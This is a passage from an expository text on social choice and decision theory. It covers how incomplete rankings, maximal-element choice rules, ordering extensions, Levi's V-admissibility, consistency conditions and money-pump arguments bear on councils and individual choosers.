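| Third | midnight buses, free fares, ten o'clock buses, no change |

Suppose the council uses the unanimity rule. The councillors agree on four of the six pairs. They all think that midnight buses are better than ten o'clock buses, and that each of the three changes is better than no change. They disagree about how free fares compare with midnight buses and with ten o'clock buses.

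| Policy | Policies strictly better than it | Policies it is not at least as good as | Maximal? | Greatest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free fares | none | midnight buses, ten o'clock buses | yes | no |
| Midnight buses | none | free fares | yes | no |
| Ten o'clock buses | midnight buses | free fares, midnight buses | no | no |
| No change | all three others | all three others | no | no |

The greatest set is empty, so Arrow's rule permits none of the four policies. If the council therefore does nothing, it gets the policy that every councillor ranks last. The maximal set is {free fares, midnight buses}, so the maximal rule permits only those two.

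Of the two gaps in the ranking, only the one between free fares and midnight buses matters. The council never needs to compare free fares with ten o'clock buses, since midnight buses already rule out the ten o'clock service. If midnight buses were better than free fares, they would be a greatest element. If free fares were better, they would be one instead, because transitivity would put them above the ten o'clock service too. So even a council that wants a greatest element needs at most one more comparison, and the rest of the ranking can stay incomplete.

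Bossert and colleagues note that when a relation includes only the rankings shared by several individual orderings, as under the unanimity rule, its maximal elements are the Pareto-efficient options. An option is Pareto-efficient if no change from it would make someone better off, by their own ranking, without making someone else worse off. The maximal rule is therefore familiar in economics, since economists have long recommended choosing efficient options without claiming that each is at least as good as every other.

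Sen applies the same reasoning to justice. Adam Smith, Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft all argued for the abolition of slavery without having to agree on what a perfectly just society would look like. Sen imagines that Smith would have given markets a larger place after abolition than Wollstonecraft would. If the options are slavery, Smith's preferred society and Wollstonecraft's, the ranking they share puts slavery below the other two, which is enough to rule it out even though those two remain unranked against each other.

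Sen's main target in that lecture is the philosopher John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from an imagined agreement among people ignorant of their own place in society. The later stages of Rawls's theory depend on these people agreeing on one set of principles. Sen doubts that they would, because impartial people can still give different weights to economic equity and personal liberty. A partial ranking on which they do agree could still guide many reforms, but it cannot settle which reform to adopt when they disagree about the reforms themselves. For example, Smith and Wollstonecraft could have agreed to abolish slavery but disagreed about what should replace it.

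### When several options remain

An obvious objection to the maximal rule is that it often leaves more than one option. The bus council still has two policies and money for one. Sen accepts that a chooser cannot decide between maximal options by reasoning alone, but he does not regret this.

As Holliday and Kelley reply, ties at the top pose the same problem for a complete ranking, and nobody concludes from them that rational choice is impossible. Arrow allowed social indifference, which he would have had to forbid altogether to guarantee a unique winner from every menu.

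The remaining decision may still call for different treatment in the two cases. Holliday and Kelley suggest that a tie might lead to a random tiebreak, and noncomparability to further deliberation. If the council has concluded that the two policies are equally good, there is little point in studying them further, and it may as well toss a coin. If it has merely failed to rank them, it might find out how many children would use the free fares, or how many night-shift workers have no other way home. (For this reason, among others, it is not obviously harmless to count unranked options as tied.)

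The council could also use a different rule for the last step, such as a majority vote between the maximal policies. Two of the three councillors prefer midnight buses to free fares, so midnight buses would win. A majority vote between two options cannot produce a cycle, but majority voting among three or more can. For Condorcet's three voters, the unanimity rule makes all three options maximal, and majority voting among them produces his cycle.

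The reply about ties only partly answers the complaint. Slight improvements break ties in a transitive ranking, so ties at the top may be fairly rare when the options differ in many small ways. But a slight improvement may not make noncomparable options comparable. Adding one stop to the midnight route would not help the council if the first councillor still preferred free fares. We should therefore expect an incomplete ranking to leave several options unbeaten more often than a complete one would. But the council cannot fix this by insisting that one of the policies must be at least as good as the other, since it still would not know which.

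### Infinite menus and sparse rankings

Theorem 5.2 guarantees a maximal element only on finite menus. Bueno, Cotrina and García (2023), in *Existence and uniqueness of maximal elements for preference relations*, use a simple example with no maximal element. The options are the points on an endless line, and larger numbers are better, so every option has a better one available. The relation is complete and transitive, so there is no greatest element either, and Arrow's rule also selects nothing. If the menu contains only the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, then 1 is the unique maximal element.

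Economists therefore put conditions on infinite menus. Bergstrom (1975), in *Maximal elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets*, proved that a continuous acyclic relation has a maximal element on any compact set. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains its own limits, as the numbers from 0 to 1 do when both ends are included. The relevant part of continuity is that if z is worse than x, so is anything close enough to z.

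The proof reduces the infinite case to the finite one:

- Suppose a compact menu has no maximal element. Then every option on it is worse than some other option on it.
- For each option x, let L(x) be the set of options worse than x. Together these sets cover the whole menu, and by continuity each of them is open, meaning that it contains everything on the menu close enough to any of its members.
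- Compactness guarantees that finitely many of these sets, say L(x₁) to L(xₙ), already cover the menu.
- Each of the options x₁ to xₙ therefore lies in one of those sets, which makes it worse than another option in the same finite list.
- So this list is a finite menu without a maximal element, and by Theorem 5.2 it contains a cycle. But the relation is acyclic, so the supposition was false.

The proof does not require completeness. Many infinite social menus are compact, such as the set of tax rates from 0 to 100 per cent, and elections and most legislative votes have finite menus.

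The more serious practical difficulty is that the rule excludes few options when a ranking has few strict preferences. In another example from Bueno and colleagues, every other number is better than 1 and no two of those other numbers are comparable, so the maximal set contains every number except 1. If R contains no strict preferences, every option on every menu is maximal, and the rule gives a society no more guidance than the global stalemate, under which everything is tied.

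The unanimity rule can easily come close to this. Suppose ten people each rank twenty policies at random, without ties. The chance that all ten agree about a given pair is 1 in 512. There are 190 pairs, so the rule ranks about 0.37 pairs on average, and more often than not it excludes nothing. Real opinions are not random, and ten people may well agree that some policies are terrible, but one person with unusual views can still keep a policy in the maximal set by ranking it first.

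A society could rank more pairs by requiring less than unanimity, but if it requires too little agreement, it risks cycles, and a cycle can leave a menu with no maximal element. Holliday and Kelley describe a supermajority rule that avoids cycles. When there are m options, x ranks strictly above y only if more than (m − 1)/m of the voters who are not indifferent between them prefer x. For three options, the threshold is two-thirds, which the majorities in Condorcet's example reach but do not exceed. For twenty options, it is 95 per cent. With only ten voters, more than 95 per cent means all ten, so the supermajority rule excludes no more policies than unanimity did.

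## Whether unranked options can be treated as equally good

The maximal rule lets the town build either the library or the clinic, just as it could if the two were tied. A defender of completeness may therefore say that an incomplete ranking makes no practical difference. The council could fill each gap in its ranking by counting the unranked options as equally good or by deciding that one is better, which would give it the complete ranking Arrow asked for.

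### Counting gaps as ties

Let R be the council's incomplete ranking, and define a new relation R′ by

xR′y if and only if not yPx.

Under R′, x is at least as good as y exactly when y is not strictly better than x under R. R′ is complete, because xPy and yPx cannot both hold. It has the same strict preferences as R, since xP′y means that xPy holds and yPx fails, and the first implies the second. R′ therefore keeps all of the council's judgements and treats the options in every unranked pair as equally good.

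Whether an option is maximal depends only on strict preferences, so R and R′ have the same maximal elements on every menu. Because R′ is complete, these are also its greatest elements:

M(S,R) = M(S,R′) = G(S,R′).

Sen proves in his 1997 article (Theorem 5.4) that anything a society chooses by the maximal rule, it could also choose by Arrow's rule with a suitably completed relation.

By Theorem 5.5, the converse fails, because the maximal rule cannot replicate every choice made by Arrow's rule. The simplest example is the empty choice from two unranked options. The maximal rule also cannot replicate some non-empty choices. In Sen's case, where xIy and yIz but x and z are noncomparable, Arrow's rule selects both options from {x,y}, both from {y,z}, and only y from {x,y,z}. For the maximal rule to exclude x from {x,y,z}, y or z would have to be strictly better than x. Since x is chosen from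 {x,y}, y is not strictly better than x, so z would have to be. By the same reasoning, excluding z would require x to be strictly better than z, but x and z cannot each be strictly better than the other.

Theorem 5.4 lets a defender of completeness redescribe the council's choices. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) credits Sen and the philosopher Gerald Gaus with the suggestion that every maximal option be treated *as if* it were optimal. The article similarly proposes that a chooser facing a cycle may treat A, B and C as if they were equally good and pick any of them. That might be a sensible way for Condorcet's voters to end their meeting, but a majority still strictly prefers A to B, so being able to act as if the options were tied is poor evidence that they are.

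### The small improvement argument

Treating unranked options as equally good causes a problem once there are three options. Let a be the original clinic, a+ the clinic with an extra hour a week, and b the library. In the council's ranking, a+ is strictly better than a, and b is unranked against both. R′ then has a+I′b and bI′a, but a+P′a. If a+ were exactly as good as b, and b exactly as good as a, then a+ should be exactly as good as a, but it is strictly better.

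So replacing R with R′ makes the council's relation complete but no longer transitive. Arrow required both properties, so the council still does not have an ordering.

Philosophers use the same three options to argue that a and b were never tied in the first place. This is the small improvement argument:

1. Neither a nor b is better than the other.
2. a+ is better than a.
3. a+ is not better than b.
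4. If a and b were equally good, anything better than a would also be better than b.
5. So a and b are not equally good.

By (1) and (5), neither a nor b is at least as good as the other, and completeness fails.

Since (4) follows from transitivity and (2) is true by construction, an opponent has to attack (1) or (3). The opponent can argue that the councillors' inability to tell which option is better does not show that neither is. The library may be better than both versions of the clinic without anyone having noticed, or the comparison may merely be vague. This reply is serious, but it does not help someone who wants to count the gap as a tie. If the library and the original clinic are exactly equal in value, (1) is true, and an extra minute a week would make the clinic better than the library. A council that cannot tell which option is better has no special reason to believe that the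 two are exactly equal.

The defender could instead give up the transitivity of indifference, as we do for someone who cannot taste small differences in sweetness. But R′ then means "not worse than", rather than "at least as good as" in the sense Arrow needed. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), the statistician Leonard Savage discussed how hard it is to distinguish indifference from incompleteness and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". That relation is complete because strict preference cannot run in both directions, so its completeness does not show whether a chooser can compare the options.

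The demanding assumption is now transitivity. R′ is transitive exactly when P is negatively transitive, and the preferences over the library and the two clinics violate that condition. When P satisfies it, a society can count all its gaps as ties and obtain an ordering, but then it gains nothing from having gaps. Holliday and Kelley use this construction to show that Arrow's other conditions still lead to a dictator.

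### Extending the ranking to an ordering

The council might do better to treat some unranked pairs as ties and rank the others strictly. A relation R* is an extension of R if it keeps all of R's weak and strict preferences. If R* is also complete and transitive, it is an ordering extension.

Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any transitive strict relation has a complete and transitive strict extension. The corresponding theorem for weak preference is that every quasi-ordering has an ordering extension. Bossert recounts in *Suzumura Consistency* (2008) that Arrow stated this version without proof in the 1963 edition of his book and that Bengt Hansson proved it in 1968. Zeller and Stevens give a computer-checked proof in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (2025).

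With finitely many options, we can construct the extension by ranking one unranked pair at a time. Take two unranked options x and y, and put x above y. To preserve transitivity, also put everything at least as good as x above everything that y is at least as good as. This never overturns an earlier strict preference. Suppose u was strictly better than v and the new step made v at least as good as u. Then v must already have been at least as good as x, and y at least as good as u. Since u was better than v, transitivity implies that y was already at least as good as x, which contradicts the assumption that x and y were unranked. Repeating the step eventually ranks every pair.

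The theorem holds under a weaker condition than transitivity. The economist Kotaro Suzumura found the exact condition, now called Suzumura consistency, in 1976. It requires that R contain no cycle of weak preferences in which at least one preference is strict. In symbols, if x₁Rx₂, x₂Rx₃ and so on up to xₙ, then xₙPx₁ must be false. This is stronger than acyclicity, which rules out only cycles in which every preference is strict.

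The condition is necessary because an ordering extension would have to keep every preference in such a cycle. Transitivity would then make x₁ at least as good as xₙ, contradicting the strict preference for xₙ over x₁. The condition is also sufficient because, if R is Suzumura consistent, adding the weak preferences that transitivity requires does not turn any strict preference into a tie. Szpilrajn's theorem then applies to the resulting relation.

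Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that when preferences are incomplete, rationality requires only this weaker condition. In his example, a teacher has a range of marks for each pupil:

| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one pupil as better than another in a subject only if their ranges of marks do not overlap. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and their English marks overlap. The teacher ranks Bob and Carol equally because each is clearly better in one subject, and leaves Ann and Carol unranked because their marks overlap in both. By transitivity Ann should rank above Carol, but Bradley thinks the teacher need not draw that conclusion. The ranking is Suzumura consistent, so it has an ordering extension, and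 Ann is above Carol in every such extension.

The example is less persuasive than it looks, because the tie between Bob and Carol is doubtful. If each is clearly better in one subject, the natural conclusion is that the teacher has not decided how to weigh maths against English. Leaving that pair unranked would remove the failure of transitivity.

Treating every unranked pair as a tie can make an ordering extension impossible. With the library and the two clinics, aR′b, bR′a+ and a+P′a form a cycle that Suzumura consistency forbids. A council that has declared both ties must therefore withdraw one before it can reach an ordering. Until it does, it can be exploited in the way Bossert describes. It would swap the improved clinic for the library, swap the library for the original clinic, and then pay to get the improved clinic back.

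### What an extension adds

Starting from the council's original ranking, there are five ordering extensions.

| Ordering, best to worst | Greatest elements |
|---|---|
| library, improved clinic, original clinic | library |
| library and improved clinic tied, original clinic | library, improved clinic |
| improved clinic, library, original clinic | improved clinic |
| improved clinic, library and original clinic tied | improved clinic |
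| improved clinic, original clinic, library | improved clinic |

Only the library and the improved clinic come top in any row, and they are also the maximal elements of the incomplete ranking. Banerjee and Pattanaik (1996), in *A note on a property of maximal sets and choice*, prove more generally that, for every reflexive and transitive R, the maximal set is the union of the greatest sets of all the orderings compatible with R.

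For finite menus the proof is short. If x is greatest in some ordering extension, nothing on the menu can be strictly better than x in R, because the extension would have kept that preference. So x is maximal. Conversely, suppose x is maximal. Using the construction above, we can close each gap between x and another option on the menu in x's favour. None of these steps puts anything above x, so x ends up at least as good as everything on the menu. x will still be greatest however we then close the remaining gaps.

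Both sides can draw some support from this result. A critic of completeness can say that the maximal rule permits only options that some reasonable-looking completed ranking would put first. A defender can say that whatever the council chooses from a given menu, it might have chosen by consulting a complete ranking. The theorem supports only that possibility, because it does not identify any one of the five orderings as correct.

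If the council adopts the first row, it accepts that the library is better than the improved clinic. That claim is consistent with everything the council believed before, but so is the opposite claim in the third row. Szpilrajn's theorem cannot provide a reason to choose between them, so the council needs some other reason, such as evidence about how many people would use each building.

The problem is clearer with Condorcet's three voters. The unanimity rule leaves A, B and C entirely unranked, so all 13 orderings of the three options extend its ranking. Adopting the ordering A, B, C would follow the first voter on every pair, although nothing in the unanimous ranking favours that voter over the others.

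A society might still have practical reasons to settle on one extension. An official who handles hundreds of similar grant applications may want a fixed ranking to treat similar applicants alike, even if the ranking is partly arbitrary. This is a good argument for having a policy, but it does not make the top-ranked application better than the second.

### Levi's stricter test

Banerjee and Pattanaik proved that an option is maximal if it is best according to at least one compatible ordering. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought maximality too permissive a standard when the chooser has more than rankings to go on. According to *Optimization and Beyond*, he held that an agent in an unresolved conflict has several permissible ways of assigning numerical values to the options, and that any weighted average of these is also permissible. An option is V-admissible if it is best under at least one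 permissible valuation, and Levi thought the agent should choose only V-admissible options.

Suppose the town has two neighbourhoods, north and south, and three possible projects. The numbers measure how much each neighbourhood would benefit.

| Project | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1 | 0 |
| Library | 0 | 1 |
| Van serving both | 0.4 | 0.4 |

One project counts as at least as good as another if it is at least as good for both neighbourhoods. No two of the three projects are then comparable, so all three are maximal. If north has a weight w between 0 and 1 and south has a weight 1 − w, the clinic scores w, the library scores 1 − w, and the van always scores 0.4. Because the weights add up to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so the van is never best and fails Levi's test.

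The van is maximal, so some compatible ordering must still put it first. One such ordering ranks the projects by the benefit to whichever neighbourhood gains less, which is 0.4 with the van and nothing with either building. The two tests give different results because the maximal rule allows every compatible ordering, while Levi's test, as applied here, allows only orderings by weighted sums of the two benefits.

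If the van instead gave each neighbourhood 0.6, it would be best whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6, and so V-admissible. Yet all three projects would still be noncomparable, so a theory that uses only R cannot distinguish the better van from the worse one. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi uses the difference between options that are second worst and options that are not to argue that we cannot always evaluate choices by comparing options two at a time.

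Lotteries give a further reason to reject the van. If the council tosses a fair coin between the clinic and the library, each neighbourhood has an expected benefit of 0.5, which is more than the van's 0.4. *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* has a similar example with uncertain payoffs. An option h is maximal when the only alternatives are f and g, but a fair mixture of f and g has greater expected utility than h under every probability the chooser considers reasonable. Adding the mixture to the menu therefore stops h from being maximal, whereas Levi's test excludes h even without the mixture. Adding lotteries does not always make the two tests agree, however. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, show that pairwise comparison can be inadequate even when the menu already contains every mixture.

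The lottery argument is strong if only expected benefits matter. But after the coin lands, one neighbourhood will have nothing, and a councillor who dislikes that inequality may reasonably prefer a guaranteed 0.4 for both. No weighted sum of these benefits can represent her view, so Levi's test excludes the van only if we have already decided that her view is impermissible.

*Optimization and Beyond* agrees with Levi that the maximal rule gives unsound advice. It leaves open whether his own test is justified, and notes that the test requires more mathematical structure than a ranking contains. In social choice, if the only information comes from ballots that rank the candidates, there are no measured benefits to average. Levi's objection is much harder to dismiss when a planner can measure gains and losses.

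### Telling a gap from a tie

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices from several menus can distinguish options a person considers equally good from options the person does not rank, even if both cases lead to the same choice from a pair. This contradicts the common belief among economists that the preferences revealed by a person's choices must be complete.

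Tied and unranked options can lead to different choices when a new option is added. Suppose a person is willing to choose either the library or the original clinic when those are the only options, and we then add the improved clinic. If the first two were tied and the person's preferences are transitive, the improved clinic is better than both, so the person should no longer choose the library. If they were unranked, the improved clinic rules out the original one, but the library is still a permissible choice. Bradley describes the same pattern, in which a new option eliminates one of two noncomparable options and leaves the other.

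This behaviour violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard requirement that if two options are both choosable from one menu, then on any other menu containing both, either both are choosable or neither is. Eliaz and Ok adopt a weaker axiom that allows this behaviour.

Their method also depends on a regularity condition, which requires that for any two noncomparable options there is a third that is strictly better or worse than one of them but unranked against the other. The improved clinic is such an option for the library and the original clinic. Without one, choices from every menu would be the same as if the two were tied, so observing those choices could not show whether the two were tied or noncomparable.

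It is also hard to observe what a person would be willing to choose. As Bradley points out, someone who takes a banana when an apple is available shows only that her preferences allowed the banana. She may have been just as willing to take the apple. Gerasimou (2021) addresses this in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* with a laboratory experiment that let participants select several options from a menu. Some had to choose, while others were free not to.

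Letting people defer a decision provides different evidence. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) finds that, among participants who sometimes deferred and whose behaviour did not fit ordinary rational choice, most were better described by a model with transitive but incomplete preferences. In that model, people choose when the menu has a most preferred option and defer when it does not. They are in effect following Arrow's rule, which is reasonable when waiting does little harm, but the council cannot rely on it because it has a deadline.

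These methods are harder to apply to a society, which rarely faces the same decision several times with slightly different sets of options. Even for individuals, they show how a chooser treats the options, which may differ from how good the options are.

### After the first stage of choice

The difference between a gap and a tie matters most once the council has narrowed its options to the maximal ones. Further study makes sense for a tentative gap but not for a known tie. However, Sen points out that some gaps in information, especially about future consequences, are impossible to close in practice. A council that can never learn how many people will need the clinic in thirty years has little reason to wait for that information before deciding.

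More information is less likely to help if the incompleteness is assertive. The council may then look for a compromise, such as a smaller clinic with a reading room. If the library and the clinic were exactly tied, the compromise would be worth choosing only if it was at least as good as both. If they are unranked, the compromise may be unranked against both and so be another maximal option, although, like the van, it may fail Levi's test.

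The council could also use a lottery, but its justification would depend on whether the options are tied or unranked. If they are tied, a coin toss is harmless because neither result is worse than the other. If they are unranked, the council cannot appeal to equal merit, but it can still say that the toss gave each project's supporters the same chance.

Some philosophers think that options like these have still been compared successfully. Ruth Chang proposed that two options may be *on a par*, a relation distinct from being better, worse or equally good. The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash has developed the idea, and takes it to be a mark of parity that a slight improvement to one option need not make it better than the other, but a large enough improvement would. When two options are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, so they are noncomparable in the terminology used here,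 and parity is no defence of completeness. The idea is still useful to the council. If one extra hour a week is not enough to put the clinic above the library, the councillors can ask, before tossing a coin, how many hours would be enough and whether the town could afford them.

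## What choosing maximal elements does to consistency

A council chooses many times from changing menus, and its choices may be inconsistent with one another even if each is defensible. Economists have proposed several conditions for consistent choice. A society that chooses maximal elements of an incomplete ranking violates one of the best known, and it can also move from one policy to a worse one through a series of permitted choices.

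### Shrinking and enlarging the menu

Let C(S) be the set of options that a chooser may choose from a menu S. Sen's condition α, also called contraction consistency, is about what happens when a menu shrinks:

α: if x is in C(S), and a smaller menu T taken from S still contains x, then x is in C(T).

Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, illustrate α with a story attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A diner offered apple or blueberry pie chooses apple, but switches to blueberry when cherry is also available. This violates α, because the diner chooses blueberry from the longer menu but not from the shorter one.

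The maximal rule satisfies α as long as R stays the same from menu to menu. If nothing in S is strictly better than x, then nothing in any subset of S is strictly better than x. The proof uses neither completeness nor transitivity. For a similar reason, an option that is maximal on each of two menus is also maximal on their union.

The trouble starts when a menu grows. Sen's condition β requires that options which are choosable together stay together:

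β: if x and y are both in C(T), and S contains everything in T, then C(S) contains both x and y or neither.

Holliday and Kelley show how the maximal rule can violate β. Let aPb be the only strict preference, with c unranked against both a and b. In the town, a is the improved clinic, b the original clinic and c the library. Then

M({b,c}) = {b,c}, but M({a,b,c}) = {a,c}.

Adding the improved clinic eliminates the original one and leaves the library, which is how unranked options differ from tied ones.

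Bradley says that violating β in such a case is "as it should be". The condition would be reasonable if the original clinic and the library were tied, but they are unranked.

When P is transitive, the maximal rule satisfies β on every menu exactly when P is negatively transitive. Suppose that x and y are both maximal in T, and that y is still maximal in the larger menu S, but some z in S is strictly better than x. Then z is not strictly better than y, because y is maximal in S, and y is not strictly better than x, because x is maximal in T. Negative transitivity then implies that z is not strictly better than x, which is a contradiction. Conversely, any three options that violate negative transitivity also violate β, in the same way as the library and the two clinics. Insisting on β therefore means requiring unranked options to behave as if they were tied, which a critic of completeness has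 no reason to accept.

Bradley raises a different objection to the maximal rule for cases where R is not transitive. In his example, a teacher has one prize to give. She ranks Ann above Bob and Bob level with Carol, but does not rank Ann against Carol. The maximal rule excludes Bob but allows Carol to win, although the teacher considers them equally good. Bradley proposes a rule called Strong Maximality, which leaves only Ann because it also excludes any option linked by a chain of ties to a beaten option.

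His rule has a drawback too. Carol can be chosen when the only other pupil is Ann or Bob, but not when both are present. If R is transitive, the two rules always permit the same choices, so a council whose ranking is a quasi-ordering does not have to decide between them.

### When the ranking changes with the menu

The proof of α assumed that R does not change, but in an election it may. If a candidate withdraws after the vote, officials could keep the relation they derived from the full ballots, or they could erase the candidate's name from every ballot and apply the procedure again. Holliday and Pacuit show that α can fail in the second case.

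Condorcet's three voters rank the three candidates symmetrically, so a procedure that is impartial between voters and between candidates must leave all three undefeated if it leaves any undefeated. If C then withdraws and is erased from the ballots, A defeats B by majority rule, because two of the three voters prefer A to B. So C's withdrawal means that B, who could have been chosen from all three, no longer can be.

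More generally, Holliday and Pacuit prove that α must sometimes fail, in this sense, for any procedure that always leaves someone undefeated and follows the majority when there are two candidates. In a three-candidate majority cycle, the procedure leaves someone undefeated even though a majority prefers another candidate to that person. If only those two run, the person who was undefeated loses.

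Holliday and Pacuit think it would be a mistake to insist on α here, because the cycle was a reason to suspend judgement about A and B, and removing C eliminates the cycle. Incompleteness does not cause the violation, since α also fails if the procedure declares the three candidates tied. The unanimity rule is not affected, because removing C never changes how it compares A with B.

Some writers call α "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which can lead readers to confuse it with Arrow's condition of that name. Condition α concerns choices from different menus when preferences are fixed, whereas Arrow's IIA concerns social rankings when people's preferences about other options change.

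### Path independence

Arrow did not argue for β. On page 120 of the 1963 edition, he appealed instead to path independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not develop the idea further. The economist Charles Plott did. Plott (1973) imagined a society that divides a long list of options into shorter ones, chooses from each, and then chooses among the winners. Its choices are path independent if every way of dividing the list gives the same result. In symbols, for any menus S and T,

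C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)),

where S ∪ T is the menu that combines S and T.

Majority rule fails this test when there is a cycle. With Condorcet's voters, suppose society first chooses from {A,B} and from {B,C}. The winners are A and B, and A then defeats B. If society instead starts with {A,C} and {B,C}, the winners are C and B, and B then defeats C. So the same votes elect A or B, depending on how the contests are arranged.

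The incomplete ranking of the library and the two clinics passes the test, even though it violates β.

| Division of {a,b,c} | Chosen from each part | Chosen from the winners |
|---|---|---|
| {a,b} and {c} | a; c | a and c |
| {a,c} and {b} | a and c; b | a and c |
| {b,c} and {a} | b and c; a | a and c |

This is an instance of a general result, which Holliday and Kelley credit to Plott: if P is transitive, choosing maximal elements is path independent. The proof for finite menus has two parts.

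- Suppose x is maximal in S ∪ T. Nothing in either menu is better than x, so x survives its own part and also the final round.
- Suppose x survives the final round, but something y in S ∪ T is better than x. Say y came from S. Either y is maximal in S, or some maximal element of S is better than y and hence, by transitivity, better than x. In both cases the final round contained something better than x, so x could not have survived it.

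Only the second part uses transitivity, and acyclicity would not be enough. The relation with xPy, yPz and xIz is acyclic, and x is the only maximal element of {x,y,z}. But if society first chooses from {x,y}, it eliminates y, the only option better than z. When it then chooses between x and z, both are maximal, so z survives.

So Arrow's defence supports the transitivity of strict preference but not completeness, because a society can leave some pairs of options unranked and still reach the same set of options by every path.

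Holliday and Kelley also question whether path independence is a reasonable demand, using an argument from earlier work by Holliday and Pacuit. It concerns an election in which Evans beats Ford by three votes, Ford beats Grant by three, and Grant beats Evans by one. Seven voters are enough to produce these margins.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | Evans, Ford, Grant |
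| 2 | Ford, Grant, Evans |
| 2 | Grant, Evans, Ford |

When all three are running, Ford's position is at least as strong as Grant's, because each loses one contest by three votes and wins the other, but Ford wins his by more. Counting Grant among the winners and leaving Ford out would be unfair to Ford and his supporters. But if Ford drops out, nobody can complain when Grant wins, since a majority prefers Grant to Evans. If Grant drops out instead, Evans may fairly be the only winner.

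These three judgements are incompatible with path independence. Suppose we split the candidates into {Evans, Ford} and {Grant}. Evans wins the first contest, so the final round is between Evans and Grant, and Grant is among its winners. Path independence then requires that the winners of the full election include Grant and exclude Ford, who was eliminated. Neither round was fair to Ford, because his large win over Grant was never counted.

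A defender of path independence could deny that Grant should beat Evans when Ford drops out, perhaps because a margin of one vote is too small to matter. But that would overrule the majority in a contest between two candidates, and I find it hard to see why a requirement about dividing up a list should justify that.

The objection does not apply to the unanimity rule, which leaves all three candidates unranked and so would not eliminate Ford. But if the objection succeeds, it also removes the premise of Arrow's appeal to path independence.

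### Keeping only one option at each stage

Plott's condition lets a society carry every acceptable option forward to the next round. Real procedures usually keep just one, which gives more force to Arrow's concern that the final choice could depend on the path taken to reach it.

Suppose the council first compares the improved clinic with the library. Both are maximal, and it chooses the library. It then compares the library with the original clinic. Both are again maximal, and it chooses the original clinic. The maximal rule permitted each choice, but the council has ended up with something worse than the improved clinic, which it could have chosen at the start.

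With an ordering this cannot happen, because whatever the council keeps is at least as good as everything it drops. Keeping any one maximal option at each stage is safe if and only if P is negatively transitive. Negative transitivity means that if a dropped option is not better than the one kept, and the one kept is not better than its replacement, then the dropped option is not better than the replacement. If P is not negatively transitive, there are options x, y and z such that x is not better than y and y is not better than z, but x is better than z. A society can then drop x for y, and y for z.

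The economist Michael Mandler draws the same contrast for an individual who trades. In *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (2009), he finds that a sequence of trades between indifferent options never leads to an inferior outcome, while trades between options the agent has not ranked can leave the agent worse off. A single choice does not distinguish the two cases.

### The money pump

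Philosophers and economists have used sequences like this to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Suppose Nadia has booked a seaside holiday that comes with £50 of spending money. She does not rank a walking holiday in the mountains against the seaside holiday, with or without the £50, but she prefers the seaside holiday with the £50 to the same holiday without it.

1. A travel agent offers her the mountains in exchange for the seaside holiday with £50. Neither is better, so she may accept, and she does.
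2. The agent then offers her the seaside holiday without the £50 in exchange for the mountains. Again neither is better, and she accepts.
3. She now has the holiday she started with and £50 less.

The argument is that rational preferences should not permit a person to trade her way to a sure loss. Nadia's preferences permit this because they have gaps, so a rational person's preferences would not have such gaps. If the seaside holiday with £50 had been exactly as good as the mountains, the mountains would have been better than the seaside holiday without the £50, and she would have refused the second trade.

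The case against cyclic preferences is stronger. Someone who strictly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has a reason to make every trade around the cycle, even for a small fee each time. Nadia may make both trades, but she has no such reason to, and she may equally refuse either. Her losses are also likely to be limited. If the agent keeps offering the trades, the seaside holiday will eventually become so expensive that the mountains are clearly better, and she will refuse to give them up.

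Bradley holds that preferences are not vulnerable to money pumps if they are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. Nadia's preferences meet that condition. This is true of pumps in which the victim considers each new option at least as good as the old one. But Nadia does not consider the mountains at least as good as the seaside holiday with £50. She trades because nothing in her preferences forbids it, so Suzumura consistency protects her only if she refuses to trade without a positive reason.

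### How to avoid the loss

Nadia could take her past choices into account by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has swapped the seaside holiday with £50 for the mountains, this rule forbids the second trade. She can follow the rule as long as she can always keep what she has, because what she has is never worse than anything she gave up.

One objection is that refusing the second trade will not bring back the £50. Someone else with the same preferences and options, who has booked the mountains but never had the £50, may take the seaside holiday, so it seems odd that Nadia may not. This would be a serious objection if the rule ever made her take something worse than she could otherwise have had, but it only narrows her choice among options that are already maximal. Her present preferences leave the decision open, so she loses nothing by letting the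 past settle it. The objection does show that she needs to remember the past, which someone with an ordering could safely forget.

Alternatively, Nadia could make a plan and keep to it. If she knows about both offers in advance, she can plan to refuse the first trade, to make only the first, or to make both. Making both is worse than refusing the first, so she should choose one of the other two plans. Critics of such resolute planning say that a rational person should always do what is best from now on, whatever she planned earlier. That is a good objection when the plan requires her to act against her preferences at the time, but here it does not, since she has no preference for the seaside holiday over the mountains. A more practical difficulty is that the agent may make her an offer that her plan does not cover.

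The simplest protection is to keep what one has unless offered something strictly better. Under this rule, Nadia keeps the seaside holiday with £50. If strict preference is transitive, a person who follows the rule never ends up with something worse than she started with, since every trade is an improvement. She also ends up with a maximal element of everything she has been offered. Her final option is at least as good as any she held earlier, so if a refused option were better than her final one, by transitivity it would also have been better than what she held when she refused it, and she would have accepted it.

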